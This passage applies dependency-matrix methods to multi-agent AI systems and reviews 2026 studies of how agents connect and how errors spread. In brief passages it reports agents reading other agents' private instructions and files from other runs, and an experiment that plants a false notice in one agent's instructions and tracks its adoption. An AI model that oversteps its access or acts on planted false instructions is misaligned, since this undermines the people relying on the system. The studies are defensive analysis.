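Programmers often build agents with an agent framework, a library of ready-made commands for defining agents, giving them tools and passing tasks between them. Software that traces ordinary function calls misses many of the resulting connections. *AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a research agent that can search the web and hand its task to an operations agent, which can send e-mails if a person approves. No function in the research agent calls the operations agent. The programmer only names the operations agent in a list of possible handoffs, and the framework transfers the task.

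AgentFlow, the program that Wang and colleagues built, recognises 143 commands from five frameworks. It turns a Python program into a graph of agents, models, prompts (the agents' written instructions), tools, memory stores and control policies, such as the rule that a person must approve e-mails. The graph has three kinds of link:

| Link | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | Two components belong together | The research agent and its model |
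| Control flow | One component can start another | From the research agent to the operations agent |
| Data flow | Information can pass from one to another | From the search tool to the research agent |

The analysis has three stages:

1. Find the framework's commands in the code and trace each name back to its definition. If an agent's list of tools includes "send_email", for example, AgentFlow looks up which tool that is. It then writes the results in one format for all five frameworks.
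2. Take each agent separately and link it to its own prompt, model, tools and memory.
3. Link the agents to one another through handoffs, messages and shared memory.

When one agent writes to a memory store and another reads from it, the graph has a path from the writer through the store to the reader. The store is therefore a component, like the database in the earlier example of five services. If each write to that database also counts as a link from the database to the service that made it, the propagation cost rises from 31% to 100%.

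The source code doesn't determine which calls will happen, because a language model decides during each run whether to search the web or hand over the task. AgentFlow deliberately includes every link the program permits, so its graph, like the visibility matrix, shows what could happen. The graph misses links that form only while the system runs.

Wang and colleagues ran AgentFlow on 5,399 programs from the code-sharing site GitHub. The median program took 14 seconds. On a sample of 60, they compared it with two earlier tools:

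| Tool | Programs analysed | Median nodes | Median links |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFlow | 59 | 17 | 28 |
| Agent-Wiz | 60 | 4 | 0 |
| Agentic Radar | 31 | 2.5 | 2 |

A tool that finds more links may still find the wrong ones. AgentFlow's published error rates don't cover the whole graph, only its warnings that text in a prompt could lead an agent to do something risky, such as deleting a file. Wang and colleagues checked 100 of these warnings by hand and judged 73 correct. In 25 of the 27 false alarms, the path through the graph was valid, but the tool at the end of it was less dangerous than AgentFlow had rated it. They also checked 100 agents that had powerful tools but no warnings from AgentFlow, and found nine missed risks. AgentFlow missed these mainly because programmers had written their own wrappers around tools or because the program attached tools while it was running. So the paths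 that AgentFlow reports are mostly real, but it misses some, and a single missing link can change the propagation cost a lot.

Across all 5,399 programs, the graphs have a median of 208 nodes and 206 links, far more than in the sample, and Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference. A connected network of 208 nodes needs at least 207 links, so many of the larger graphs are probably in several pieces. An analyst would have to separate those pieces before calculating anything. AgentFlow also leaves out finished products such as Claude Code, and it works less well when programmers have invented their own way of connecting agents.

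Wang and colleagues did not calculate a propagation cost, and apparently nobody has published one for an agent program. The closest work is *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026), which proposes that banks keep their agents in a directed graph and, when one agent fails a safety check, block every agent that depends on it directly or indirectly. In the paper's simulation of 17 agents, one failure blocked six others and left ten running. In DSM terms, the failed agent had a fan-in visibility of 7 out of 17 (counting itself), or 41%. Averaging fan-in visibility over all 17 agents would give the propagation cost.

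### Which way each mark points

An analyst first has to reverse AgentFlow's data-flow arrows. If data flows from B to A, then A depends on B, so the mark belongs in row A, column B. Skipping this step doesn't change the propagation cost or the cyclic groups, but it swaps fan-in and fan-out. A memory store that every agent reads would then appear to depend on every agent.

A control-flow arrow can imply a dependency in either direction. When an agent calls a tool, the arrow runs from the agent to the tool. Changing how the tool works may require rewriting the agent, so the agent depends on the tool and the arrow matches the dependency. But the agent also determines when the tool runs, and recording that dependency would put the mark in the opposite cell.

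Each reading answers a different question. A design dependency of A on B means that if someone redesigns B, they may have to redesign A. With run-time influence, A depends on B if what B outputs now can alter what A does next. The analyst has to choose one of them before converting any links:

| Link | As a design dependency | As run-time influence |
|---|---|---|
| An agent uses a model or prompt | Agent on model or prompt | Agent on model or prompt |
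| An agent calls a tool and gets a result | Agent on tool | Each on the other |
| An agent calls another agent and gets a result | Caller on the other agent | Each on the other |
| An agent reads from a memory store | Agent on store | Agent on store |
| An agent writes to a memory store | Agent on store | Store on agent |

AgentFlow's bindings have no direction, so the analyst must assign one. This is easy for models, since replacing a model can change the agent but rewriting the agent doesn't change the model. Assigning a direction is harder for the approval rule. The rule determines whether the e-mail tool runs, but replacing the tool may also require rewriting the rule.

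### One system, two matrices

Suppose an AI system writes short reports with charts. An orchestrator O, which is an agent that divides up the work, calls a research agent R and a writing agent W. R uses a search tool S, and W uses a code runner X to draw the charts. R and W share a memory store M, which both of them read and write. All three agents run on the same language model, L. Apart from the links to L, the design dependencies are:

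```
     ┌──> R ──> S
     │    └────────┐
O ───┤             ├──> M
     │    ┌────────┘
     └──> W ──> X
```

The next table combines both matrices. A 1 marks a dependency in both, and an r marks one that exists only as run-time influence. The last two columns give each component's fan-out visibility.

| | O | R | W | S | X | M | L | Design fan-out | Run-time fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
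| **O** | | 1 | 1 | | | | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| **R** | r | | | 1 | | 1 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| **W** | r | | | | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| **S** | | r | | | | | | 1 | 7 |
| **X** | | | r | | | | | 1 | 7 |
| **M** | | r | r | | | | | 1 | 7 |
| **L** | | | | | | | | 1 | 1 |

The matrix has nine design dependencies. O reaches all seven components, R reaches itself, S, M and L, and W reaches itself, X, M and L. The other four reach only themselves. The total is 7 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 19 of 49 entries, a propagation cost of 39%. The dependencies form no cycles, so engineers could design S, M, L and X first, then R and W, and finally O.

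Run-time influence adds six more links. R's findings affect what O does next, O's instructions affect R, and the same is true of every other pair that exchanges requests and results or reads and writes. Only the links to L stay one-way, because an agent's request doesn't change the model for the other components. Each of the six components other than L now reaches all seven, and L reaches only itself. That makes 6 × 7 + 1 = 43 of 49 entries, or 88%, and puts six of the seven components in the Core.

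The system is the same in both calculations, so someone could publish the 39% to present it as separable or the 88% to present it as tightly coupled.

The design matrix may leave out some dependencies. R and W both depend on M, but W may also need R's notes in a certain form, such as a list with a source for every claim. If a programmer changes how R writes its notes, W may need new instructions. Parnas found this problem in the indexing program, where every module relied on one storage format. Adding W's dependency on R raises the design figure from 39% to 43%. If R also relies on the form of W's notes, the two agents form a cyclic group and the figure rises to 47%. AgentFlow can detect that both agents use M, but an analyst would have to read the prompts to learn what form of notes each agent needs.

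### Why run-time matrices saturate

A call that returns a result creates a cycle between two components, because the request affects the component that receives it and the result affects the caller. Almost every link in an AI system is a call of this kind. Cycles that share a component belong to the same cyclic group, so one large group contains nearly every component.

Once this has happened, the propagation cost depends only on the number of components. Suppose a connected system has N components, including one shared model, and every link is two-way except the ones to the model. All the components except the model reach all N, and the model reaches only itself:

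```
propagation cost = [ (N − 1) × N + 1 ] / N²

N = 6:    31 / 36   = 86%
N = 7:    43 / 49   = 88%
N = 20:  381 / 400  = 95%
```

The figure would be the same whether the agents formed a line, a star around one orchestrator, or a network in which every agent is connected to every other. It is therefore useless for comparing ways of connecting a given set of components.

Removing the shared memory from the report-writing system illustrates this. The run-time figure falls only from 88% to 86%, since the two agents, R and W, still influence each other through O. The design figure moves in the wrong direction, from 39% to 42%. The memory, M, depended on nothing, so its row was almost all zeros, and without it 15 of 36 entries are 1 instead of 19 of 49. The average number of components that a change can reach is a more sensible measure here, since it falls from 2.7 to 2.5 in the design matrix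 and from 6.1 to 5.2 in the run-time matrix.

Narayanan and Nagaraj avoid saturation by requiring their graph to have no cycles. An agent that uses another's output is downstream of it, and failures spread only downstream. This keeps the number of blocked agents manageable, but it rules out the groups of mutually dependent agents that a DSM analyst wants to find. Narayanan and Nagaraj acknowledge that graphs that are supposed to have no cycles can contain hidden feedback loops, and they treat those loops separately.

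Records of agent runs have a similar problem. They list the steps in order, but Zhao (2026), in *GRADE*, points out that they don't show which earlier results each step relied on. Where a record contains no clues, an analyst can assume that every step used all the earlier ones, but Zhao found that the resulting graph contains no information beyond the size of the run. Under this assumption, the propagation cost also depends only on the number of steps. It is 55% for every run of ten steps and 50.5% for every run of a hundred.

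Zhao also tested whether dependencies that did leave traces, such as two steps using the same file, helped predict which runs failed in six collections of agent runs. As a control, Zhao rewired the dependencies so that each step relied on the same number of earlier steps but on different ones. After correction for multiple tests, the real dependencies didn't predict failure better than the rewired ones in any collection. The test was narrow, because two of the four measures of structure were necessarily identical in both versions. But the rewiring is a good control for any AI system matrix. A saturated matrix can't pass it, because every rewiring that keeps the system connected and its links two-way has the same propagation cost.

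### Ways to make the run-time matrix informative

An analyst can change the rules for the run-time matrix in several ways. Their effects on the report-writing system differ a great deal:

| Rule | Entries | Propagation cost | Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original run-time matrix | 43 of 49 | 88% | 6 of 7 |
| Tools without memory depend on nothing | 31 of 49 | 63% | 4 of 7 |
| The shared model is a bus and left out | 36 of 36 | 100% | 6 of 6 |
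| Each tool is part of its agent | 21 of 25 | 84% | 4 of 5 |
| Each agent's prompt is a separate component | 64 of 100 | 64% | 6 of 10 |

The second row is the easiest to justify, because a stateless tool, which keeps nothing after it answers a request, can't pass information from one agent to another. The analyst can therefore keep R's dependency on S and drop the reverse link, and do the same for W and X. This leaves O, R, W and M in the Core, the components that can carry information between agents. The rule matters even more when agents share a tool. If R and W both used S, two-way links would connect them through S even though S can't pass information between them.

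The analyst has to know whether a tool is stateless. If the code runner keeps files between requests, it is also a memory store and belongs in the Core. The propagation cost is then 76%.

*Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) offers a way to handle links the analyst is unsure about. Each link in its graph has a condition that determines whether a change passes on. Links known to be irrelevant stop the spread, and the method calculates which components a change definitely affects and which it might affect if the uncertain links also transmit it. Suppose S and X are stateless, but nobody knows whether the agents act on the notes in M. The propagation cost is then between 57% and 63%. Reporting this range is more honest than reporting one figure, and its width shows how much depends on the uncertain links. The range still relies on the graph being complete, which the method can't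 prove.

Zhao's dependency labels would help decide which links are uncertain. A dependency is "observed" if the record shows the access, "declared" if programmers added logging to capture it, and "inferred" if it rests on an assumption. Even an observed dependency shows only that two steps used the same resource, and the second step may have ignored what it read.

Setting the shared model apart as a bus makes saturation worse, because L was the only component outside the Core. It still helps with clustering, because a model that every agent uses would otherwise pull all the agents into one group. But it hides the agents' shared dependence on that model. Narayanan and Nagaraj note that model providers can update their models on their own schedule, so all three agents could change on the same day without anyone at the user's firm editing them. An analyst who sets L apart should report separately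 how many agents run on it.

The last two rows of the table show that propagation cost depends on how finely the system is divided into components. AgentFlow lists prompts separately, while an engineer drawing the system by hand would probably treat each prompt as part of its agent. Listing them separately lowers the propagation cost from 88% to 64% in the run-time matrix and from 39% to 27% in the design matrix. The average number of components reached barely changes, going from 6.1 to 6.4 in the run-time matrix and staying at 2.7 in the design matrix. Any comparison of propagation cost between two AI systems therefore has to use the same list of component types for both.

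### Separate matrices and weighted links

Another option is to give each type of link its own matrix, as Pimmler and Eppinger did for the climate control system. AgentFlow's links already have types, so this takes little extra work:

| Run-time links recorded | Entries out of 49 | Largest cyclic group |
|---|---|---|
| Calls: which component starts which | 13 | None |
| Requests and results | 27 | O, R, W, S, X |
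| Memory reads and writes | 13 | R, W, M |
| Use of the model | 10 | None |

The call and memory matrices each have a propagation cost of 27%, but only the memory matrix has a cyclic group. Removing M eliminates that group and leaves the memory matrix with nothing off the diagonal, so the shared store's contribution is easier to see here than in the combined matrix.

The disadvantage is that some chains use several types of link. A false search result can pass from S to R as a result, from R to M as a write, and from M to W as a read. None of the four matrices contains the whole chain, so the analyst also needs the combined matrix to trace how far an error could spread.

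Analysts can also limit the length of the chains they count. *Blast Radius* (2026) does this for edits to source code by counting only the files or functions within a chosen number of dependency links of the edit. In the run-time matrix of the report-writing system, the propagation cost is 45% for direct links, 76% for chains of up to two links, 84% for three and 88% for four. A limit of one or two avoids saturation in this case, but the limit is arbitrary, and an error that agents copy unchanged will spread beyond two links.

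Weighting the links deals with the problem more directly. If each link passes a change on half the time, independently of the others, a change reaches an expected 26% of the system in the design matrix and 45% in the run-time matrix. Weighting shrinks the gap between them from 49 percentage points to 19. The run-time matrix is no longer saturated, because a change is much less likely to travel a route of four links than a direct one. The 50% rate is an assumption, and a useful matrix would need a measured rate for each link.

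*Position* (2026), a theoretical paper on systems of agents, replaces the marks with a matrix of Jacobians, derivatives that measure how strongly a small change in one agent's output affects another agent. It uses them to analyse how a disturbance at one agent spreads to the final result. Like Narayanan and Nagaraj's graph, its system has no cycles. Derivatives are also better suited to agents that exchange numbers than to agents that exchange text, where a single word such as "not" can reverse what the next agent does.

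### Matrices drafted by language models

AgentFlow needs source code, but a company that buys an agent as an online service may have only the documentation. A language model could draft the matrix from that documentation. An early method, Auto-DSM, asks the model one question about each pair of components. In *Using a Large Language Model to generate a Design Structure Matrix* (2023), it reproduced 357 of the 462 entries (77%) in a published matrix for a diesel engine.

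Bank and Herber tested five models on a power screwdriver and a CubeSat, a type of small satellite. When the models received the list of components, the best accuracy was about 80% for the screwdriver and 89% for the satellite, excluding entries for which a model answered "unsure". The best results were lower when the models also had to identify the components. Giving them more reference documents didn't reliably help. Newer models would probably do better. But the matrices recorded which parts of the screwdriver were close together and which parts of the satellite belonged to which, and both are easier to find in a document than whether a change to one part would require a change to another.

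In *Auto-DSM Under the Lens*, Potters and Hofman (2026) compared model-drafted matrices with human-validated ones for an invented system and a refrigerator, and repeated the runs to check whether the results stayed the same. With well-structured documents, the models produced plausible and highly reproducible matrices. However, they were still sensitive to ambiguous text, inconsistent definitions of a dependency and the wording of the prompt, and they sometimes gave an answer when they should have abstained. A reproducible matrix can still be wrong, because a model can apply the same wrong definition of "depends on" in every run.

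Inconsistent definitions of a mark are a particular danger for AI systems. The sentence "the agent sends queries to the search tool" in a system's documentation supports one mark if marks represent design dependencies, and two if they represent run-time influence. A model that isn't told which definition to use may apply one to some pairs and the other to the rest, and the resulting matrix would not correctly represent either relationship.

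Accuracy is also a poor guide to whether a matrix is good enough for these measures. The design matrix of the report-writing system has 42 off-diagonal entries, and only nine of them are 1. A model that marked no dependencies would be right about the other 33 and score 79%. Now suppose a model makes only one mistake, marking the memory store as dependent on the orchestrator, perhaps because of a statement in the documentation that the orchestrator "manages" the store. Its accuracy is 98%, but the false mark closes a cycle through O, R, W and M, and the propagation cost rises from 39% to 63%.

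Missing marks do less harm in this example, since leaving out any one of the nine real dependencies gives a figure of at least 35%. Someone reviewing a draft matrix should therefore start with the marks that close a cycle and check each one against the documentation or with the people who built the system.

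## What running AI systems show about dependencies and the spread of errors

Some of an AI system's connections form only while it is running, after its source code and documentation have been written. *Loosely-Structured Software* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that choose their tools and partners during a run by comparing the task with written descriptions of what each one can do. Such a system may also rewrite the files that hold its agents' instructions and skills, so an agent's behavior can change without a programmer editing the code.

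Suppose the planner in the holiday service can choose from a directory of 50 booking agents. A matrix that marks every permitted link gives the planner 50 dependencies, but the planner may use only three of them in a typical week. If the planner adds a line to its own instructions to check every price with one agent, that agent becomes far more important, even though the source code stays the same. Zhang and colleagues mainly offer a vocabulary for designing such systems and report only basic experiments, so it is unclear how often this happens in practice.

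### Matrices built from logs

An analyst can also build the matrix from a log of the messages that agents sent and the files they read and wrote. This matrix contains only links that the system used. A log also gives the order of events, which matters because an early message can't carry a later error. Here is a possible log for one run of the report-writing system, leaving out the tools and the language model:

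| Step | Event | Direction of influence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The orchestrator instructs the research agent | O → R |
| 2 | The research agent writes notes in the shared memory | R → M |
| 3 | The research agent reports back | R → O |
| 4 | The orchestrator instructs the writing agent | O → W |
| 5 | The writing agent reads the notes | M → W |
| 6 | The writing agent saves its draft in the shared memory | W → M |
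| 7 | The writing agent reports back | W → O |

If we ignore the order of the steps, all four components can influence one another and the propagation cost is 100%. But the research agent receives nothing after step 1, so neither the writing agent nor the memory can affect it. That leaves 14 of 16 entries, or 88%. An error that appears just before step 5 can reach three components, including the one where it starts, if it starts in the memory or the writing agent. If it starts in either of the other two, it stays there. The propagation cost from that point is 8 out of 16, or 50%.

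The rule behind cyclic groups also fails when time order is taken into account. In a DSM, if O and R depend on each other and O and W depend on each other, then R and W must also depend on each other, at least indirectly. In this log, O and R can influence each other, as can O and W, but W can't influence R. The groups therefore don't have definite boundaries, and analysts can't use the earlier procedure to find the Core in a time-ordered matrix.

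### The networks that coding teams formed

Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, collected logs of this kind from 1,902 runs in which teams of agents wrote small Python programs. The components are agents and files, and each message, file write and file read is a timestamped link between them. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most teams had one, two, four or eight agents, and one extension used up to sixteen.

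There were two main tasks. In the distributed task, each agent received part of the specification for a single function, and the team had to piece the whole together. In the chained task, each agent wrote one or more consecutive steps of a calculation, without seeing the requirements for the other steps. Destefanis and Aste treated two agents as linked if at least one of them had sent the other two or more messages. Their averages imply these shares of all possible links:

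| Agents | Distributed task | Chained task |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 90% |
| 4 | 97% | 52% |
| 8 | 78% | 43% |
| 16 | not tested | 2% |

Agents running the same model, all free to message anyone, formed a dense network on one task and a sparse one on the other. A matrix from one task is therefore a poor guide to how the same agents will interact on another. The effect of team size is less certain because both tasks had only four parts, so half the agents in teams of eight had no part of their own. In the distributed task, these agents sent 62% of the messages.

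The 2% figure comes from a longer chain with sixteen steps, so every agent had work to do. By this measure the team looks almost completely disconnected, but the measure leaves out broadcasts, which are messages to the whole team. On this chain, teams of eight sent an average of 34.6 messages to named agents and 12.3 broadcasts per run, while teams of sixteen sent 12.2 and 34.0. In a team of sixteen, a broadcast can influence all fifteen other agents, so if each agent sent just one, a matrix that included broadcasts would be full.

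Many links were also brief. In one of two sessions on the distributed task, 90% of the pairs that ever communicated first did so within the first fifth of the messaging period. In the other session, teams of eight took about three-fifths of the period to reach 90%. Destefanis and Aste interpret the early burst as a round of introductions, though they didn't analyse what the messages said. A matrix that doesn't record when messages were sent gives these early messages the same weight as later exchanges about finished work.

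Shared files changed how information travelled between agents. In a follow-up, teams of eight in which two agents had received conflicting rules sent 134 messages per run when files were optional and 26 when they had to coordinate through files. A matrix of messages alone would make the agents look more separable, even though they were now reading one another's notes. On the distributed task, requiring files also cut the text that teams of eight generated by about 42%. On the chained task, the requirement increased it by 10%, because those agents were already passing their work through files.

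In some teams, one agent was a coordinator only because its instructions gave it that title, which produced no hub in the message network and did not reliably improve success. By contrast, *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) studied teams where a lead agent received every worker's results. With the paper's strongest model and one set of instructions, 84% of messages went from workers to the lead, and workers rarely contacted each other. An analyst who assumes a star-shaped network because a prompt mentions a coordinator may therefore be wrong.

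### Links that logs reveal and links they miss

The logs contain connections that nobody designed. Agents opened another agent's private instructions in 129 runs, and in 18 runs they read files left by a different run. An analyst would normally treat two runs as separate systems, and no tool that reads source code would have found a link between them. The logs are also incomplete, because they don't include files that agents opened or changed through the command line.

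One run is also a small sample. Destefanis and Aste collected results for teams without a coordinator in two sessions, using identical instructions. The number of messages differed significantly between sessions in none of 27 comparisons on the chained task, but in 13 of 27 on the distributed task. In one case, the average fell from 31.4 messages per run to 2.0. Building a matrix from many runs would be safer, with each cell showing the share of runs in which the link appeared.

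Frequent communication between agents doesn't show that they have dealt with a dependency. In an eight-step invoice calculation, the specification told the agent writing step 7 to pass on the tax unrounded, and the agent writing step 8 to round everything at the end. When eight agents wrote one step each, all ten runs failed because the steps handled rounding inconsistently, although the agents discussed rounding in every run. Teams of two and four, in which one agent wrote both steps, succeeded in nine runs out of ten. The two steps had to be designed together, and giving both to one agent worked better than having two agents discuss them.

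### An equation for the spread of a false statement

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how often agents accept what other agents tell them by tracking a false statement through small systems built with six agent frameworks. They put a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in the first agent's instructions. An agent counted as having adopted the notice if its output repeated or relied on it without rejecting it.

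In five of the six systems, every agent adopted the notice. In the sixth, an average of 89% did. These rates are less surprising given that the systems had only three or four agents and the notice was in one agent's standing instructions, where the others couldn't remove it.

Xie and colleagues model the spread with one equation for each agent:

```
s_i(next round) = (1 − δ) × s_i
                  + (1 − s_i) × [1 − product over all j of (1 − β × a_ij × s_j)]
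```

Here s_i is the probability that agent i has currently adopted the statement. The correction rate δ is the chance that an agent drops the statement in a given round, and the transmission rate β is the chance that an agent picks it up from another agent that has adopted it. The entry a_ij is 1 if agent i reads agent j's output, so the matrix has the same layout as a DSM.

The long bracket is the chance that at least one source passes the statement on. For example, an agent might read the output of two others, each of which has adopted the statement with probability 0.5. If β is 0.4, each source has a 0.2 chance of passing it on, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. Like the change prediction method for helicopters, the calculation treats the sources as independent.

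When few agents have adopted the statement, the equation simplifies to a repeated multiplication by the matrix. The long-run growth factor per round is then 1 − δ + β × ρ, where ρ is the spectral radius, the largest absolute eigenvalue of the matrix. This gives the criterion:

```
a false statement grows if  β × ρ > δ
```

To estimate the rates, Xie and colleagues used five agents and a random codeword in place of a false statement. They ran 20 trials of five rounds for each arrangement of agents. The spectral radii below follow from their descriptions of the networks:

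| Arrangement | ρ | β | δ | β × ρ | Final coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star with replies | 2 | 0.67 | 0.000 | 1.34 | 100% |
| Every agent reads every other | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 1.48 | 98% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92% |

Coverage is the average share of agents whose output contained the codeword. Repeating a codeword is easier than being persuaded by a false claim, so these rates may not apply to ordinary errors.

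### Testing the spectral criterion

The criterion fails for the one-way chain. The chain has no cycles, so its spectral radius ρ is zero and β × ρ can't exceed δ. The codeword still reached 92% of the agents, because it only had to pass once from each agent to the next. If only the first agent starts with the codeword, the full equation with the fitted rates gives an expected coverage of 93% after four rounds.

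The spectral radius describes only long-run behavior. In the simplified equation, a codeword that starts in the first agent spreads to the equivalent of 13 agents after four rounds, although the system has only five. The total doesn't start to shrink for hundreds of rounds, long after most agents would have finished.

The appendix also shows a problem with the fit. The codeword started in one agent, but Xie and colleagues started the fitted model with the same coverage in all five, equal to the average after the first observed round. In the model, the first agent in the chain reads from no other agent, so its coverage can only fall, while the last agent starts with coverage before the codeword could have reached it. The fitted curve can still match the overall average, but 0.92 isn't a clean measurement of how often one agent passed the codeword to the next. The criterion still fails, because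 the spectral radius of a one-way chain is zero whatever the starting values are.

A variant of the chain, in which Xie and colleagues gave each of the four links a 30% chance of a return link, supports the same conclusion. With at least one return link, the spectral radius is at least 1 and the criterion predicts growth. But final coverage was 82%, lower than in the one-way chain.

For a matrix of ones and zeros, the spectral radius is zero if there are no cycles and at least 1 if there are any. All the fitted values of β were at least 0.37 and all the values of δ were at most 0.025, so any cycle satisfied the criterion. In these experiments, the criterion gave the same results as a search for cyclic groups. It could be more informative for agents that often correct one another, since δ would then be large enough to affect the result. Xie and colleagues call it a heuristic, not a calibrated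 predictor of risk.

### Hubs and leaves

Star-shaped systems provide a direct test of reachability. In the LangGraph and CrewAI systems, a supervisor gives work to several workers, which report back. Every agent can influence every other, so they form one cyclic group and the propagation cost is 100%. According to the visibility matrix, it makes no difference where an error starts. In practice it made a large difference:

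| Framework | Notice starts with the supervisor | Notice starts with a worker |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% |
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% |

Both systems had four agents in the main experiment. If this test used the same teams, a single affected agent would give a rate of 25%. The low figures therefore suggest that the notice often did not persist even in the worker that received it.

Xie and colleagues explain the difference with the principal eigenvector, which assigns each agent a weight for how much an error starting there contributes to early growth. In a star with three workers, the supervisor's weight is about 1.7 (√3) times a worker's. The weights correctly predict a higher rate for the supervisor, but the observed rates differed by factors of 10.3 and 6.3. The full equation is no more accurate. With the rates fitted to the five-agent star, it predicts that a statement starting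 with a worker will reach 98% of the agents after five rounds.

The model's likely weakness is that it uses one transmission rate for every link. A supervisor gives workers instructions, but workers only give the supervisor information to consider. In LangGraph, the supervisor also decides which worker acts next, so a worker with a false belief may never get a turn. A better model would need a separate rate for each direction and a record of which agents acted. Without these, a propagation cost of 100% means only that every agent has a direct or indirect path to every other.

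### When later agents correct errors

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, found that errors could shrink as they passed along a chain of agents. They asked the agents about ten topics, including photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each later agent received the original question and all the earlier answers, and wrote a new answer. A program split every answer into claims and scored how poorly they were supported, from 0 to 1.

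| Chain | First agent | Last agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 0.413 | 0.345 | 0.84 |
| Three agents | 0.422 | 0.272 | 0.64 |

Later agents corrected or weakened 54.6% of individual claims and made 7.3% worse. In another 15.2%, they deleted claims or made supposed corrections that damaged something true. This helps explain why factual accuracy fell slightly in the three-agent chains, from 0.789 to 0.769, even as the error score improved.

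The order of the models may account for much of the improvement. GPT-5.3's average score exactly matches the average for the first position, and LLaMA-3-70B's exactly matches the score for the third, so GPT-5.3 seems to have always gone first and LLaMA last. LLaMA might have scored 0.272 without the earlier answers, so the ratios don't isolate the effect of passing an answer along.

Still, the result differs greatly from the 92% coverage in the codeword experiment, although both used one-way chains. Jamshidi and colleagues studied mistakes that arose in an answer and let later agents rewrite it, while Xie and colleagues planted a codeword and checked whether it survived. Systems with the same dependencies can have opposite tendencies to preserve errors, so engineers need to measure how the kind of error they care about spreads.

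### Errors that agents share without communicating

Agents can also fail together when no message passes between them. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), two agents running on the same model failed 39.4% and 37.2% of their missions. Of the missions that at least one agent failed, both failed 90%. If the failures had been independent, that share would have been about 24%. The same pattern appeared in arrangements where the agents never saw each other's output, so messages can't fully explain it.

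Some missions are harder than others, so even two agents with nothing in common would tend to fail the same ones. Using models from different companies reduced the association between the agents' failures but didn't remove it. The association was weakest when two agents with models from different companies worked in parallel, and even then the odds that one failed were about 18 times as high when the other had failed.

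*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. It puts the usual correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. Shared difficulty probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because people also find some events harder to predict than others.

Models often choose the same wrong answer, too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not identify which one. Adding agents to check one another may therefore help much less than one would expect from the number of agents.

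Models might not stop sharing errors as they improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. It also found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, despite no publicly stated connection between them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that counting providers or model families may overstate how diverse a system is.

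*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) tested 48 versions of a program, written with different combinations of agent, model and programming language. The versions didn't fail independently, and groups that failed on the same inputs included versions written by different agents and in different languages.

A DSM can represent some of these common causes, since agents that run on the same model all depend on it. An analyst can find pairs with a common cause by multiplying the visibility matrix by its transpose, which gives the number of components each pair has in common. In the design matrix of the report-writing system, the research and writing agents have two components in common, the shared memory and the language model.

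*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) points to less obvious common causes, such as a shared search index, monitoring data or the service behind several tools. An analyst can add these to the matrix as components too. But if two companies trained their models on similar data, the matrix would show no common component, because that data isn't part of the running system. Only a test of how often the models fail together would reveal the connection.

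### Measures of output coupling

Communication might make agents' answers more alike even when no identifiable error passes between them. Liu (2026) tested this in *BOUNDARY_SYNC* with five GPT-4o agents that had different personas, such as an activist and a traditionalist. Each agent repeatedly assessed gender stereotypes at work by assigning probabilities to five categories. At intervals, Liu gave each agent its own previous answer and the others' average answer, and told it how much weight to put on each.

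Liu measured the distance between each agent's new answer and the previous blend, and divided it by the distance for isolated agents. A ratio below 1 means the agents shifted less than isolated agents did. The ratio was 0.80 with communication and 0.98 without it. When irrelevant Wikipedia text replaced the other agents' answers, the ratio was 1.08, so the effect didn't come merely from a longer prompt.

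However, the ratio compares an agent with its own past, and the messages reminded each agent of its earlier answer. Liu acknowledges that this reminder alone could have made the answers more consistent. With three agents instead of five, the ratio was 1.14, which would mean that communication made the agents shift more. Liu gives no confidence interval for that figure, but the ratio is hard to use as a test of coupling because the direction of the effect may depend on team size.

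In a variant of the experiment, the effect lasted only while the other agents' answers were in the prompt. The average distance was 0.046 in rounds with those answers and 0.116 in rounds without them. This fits the argument for time-ordered matrices, since a link that an agent used an hour ago may have no influence now.

Another paper, *The Contagion Tensor* (Liu, 2026), used a related ratio based on how far each agent's answers are from giving every category the same probability. When agents with identical personas exchanged text, the ratio was between 1.00 and 1.03 for DeepSeek and 1.02 for GPT-4o-mini, so communication alone had little measurable effect. With different personas, DeepSeek's ratio fell to 0.88, so the result in the other paper may depend on distinct personas.

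*The Contagion Tensor* is more useful for its audit of earlier claims. In a simulation, agents working with images had an average ratio of 1.40, which looked like evidence that images amplify coupling. Liu then switched off a part of the simulator that distorted the answers in the image conditions, and the ratio fell to 0.87. The apparent discovery had been built into the program. The audit also marks these claims as unverified:

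| Earlier claim | Problem found in the audit |
|---|---|
| Spectral radius predicts coupling | Connected agents didn't differ significantly from the null baseline (p = 0.59) |
| Combining text and images amplifies coupling in most conditions | The experiment had no proper baseline |
| Authority amplifies coupling | Results ranged from 0 to 15 across versions of the experiment |

One claim that survived the audit is also doubtful. GPT-4o-mini agents that received real images had a ratio of 1.72, which Liu interprets as strong coupling. But the baseline was isolated agents working with text, so the ratio combines the effects of communicating and seeing images. In *BOUNDARY_SYNC*, image agents also had a ratio above 1 against a text baseline, but it fell to 0.83 when Liu compared them with image agents that didn't communicate.

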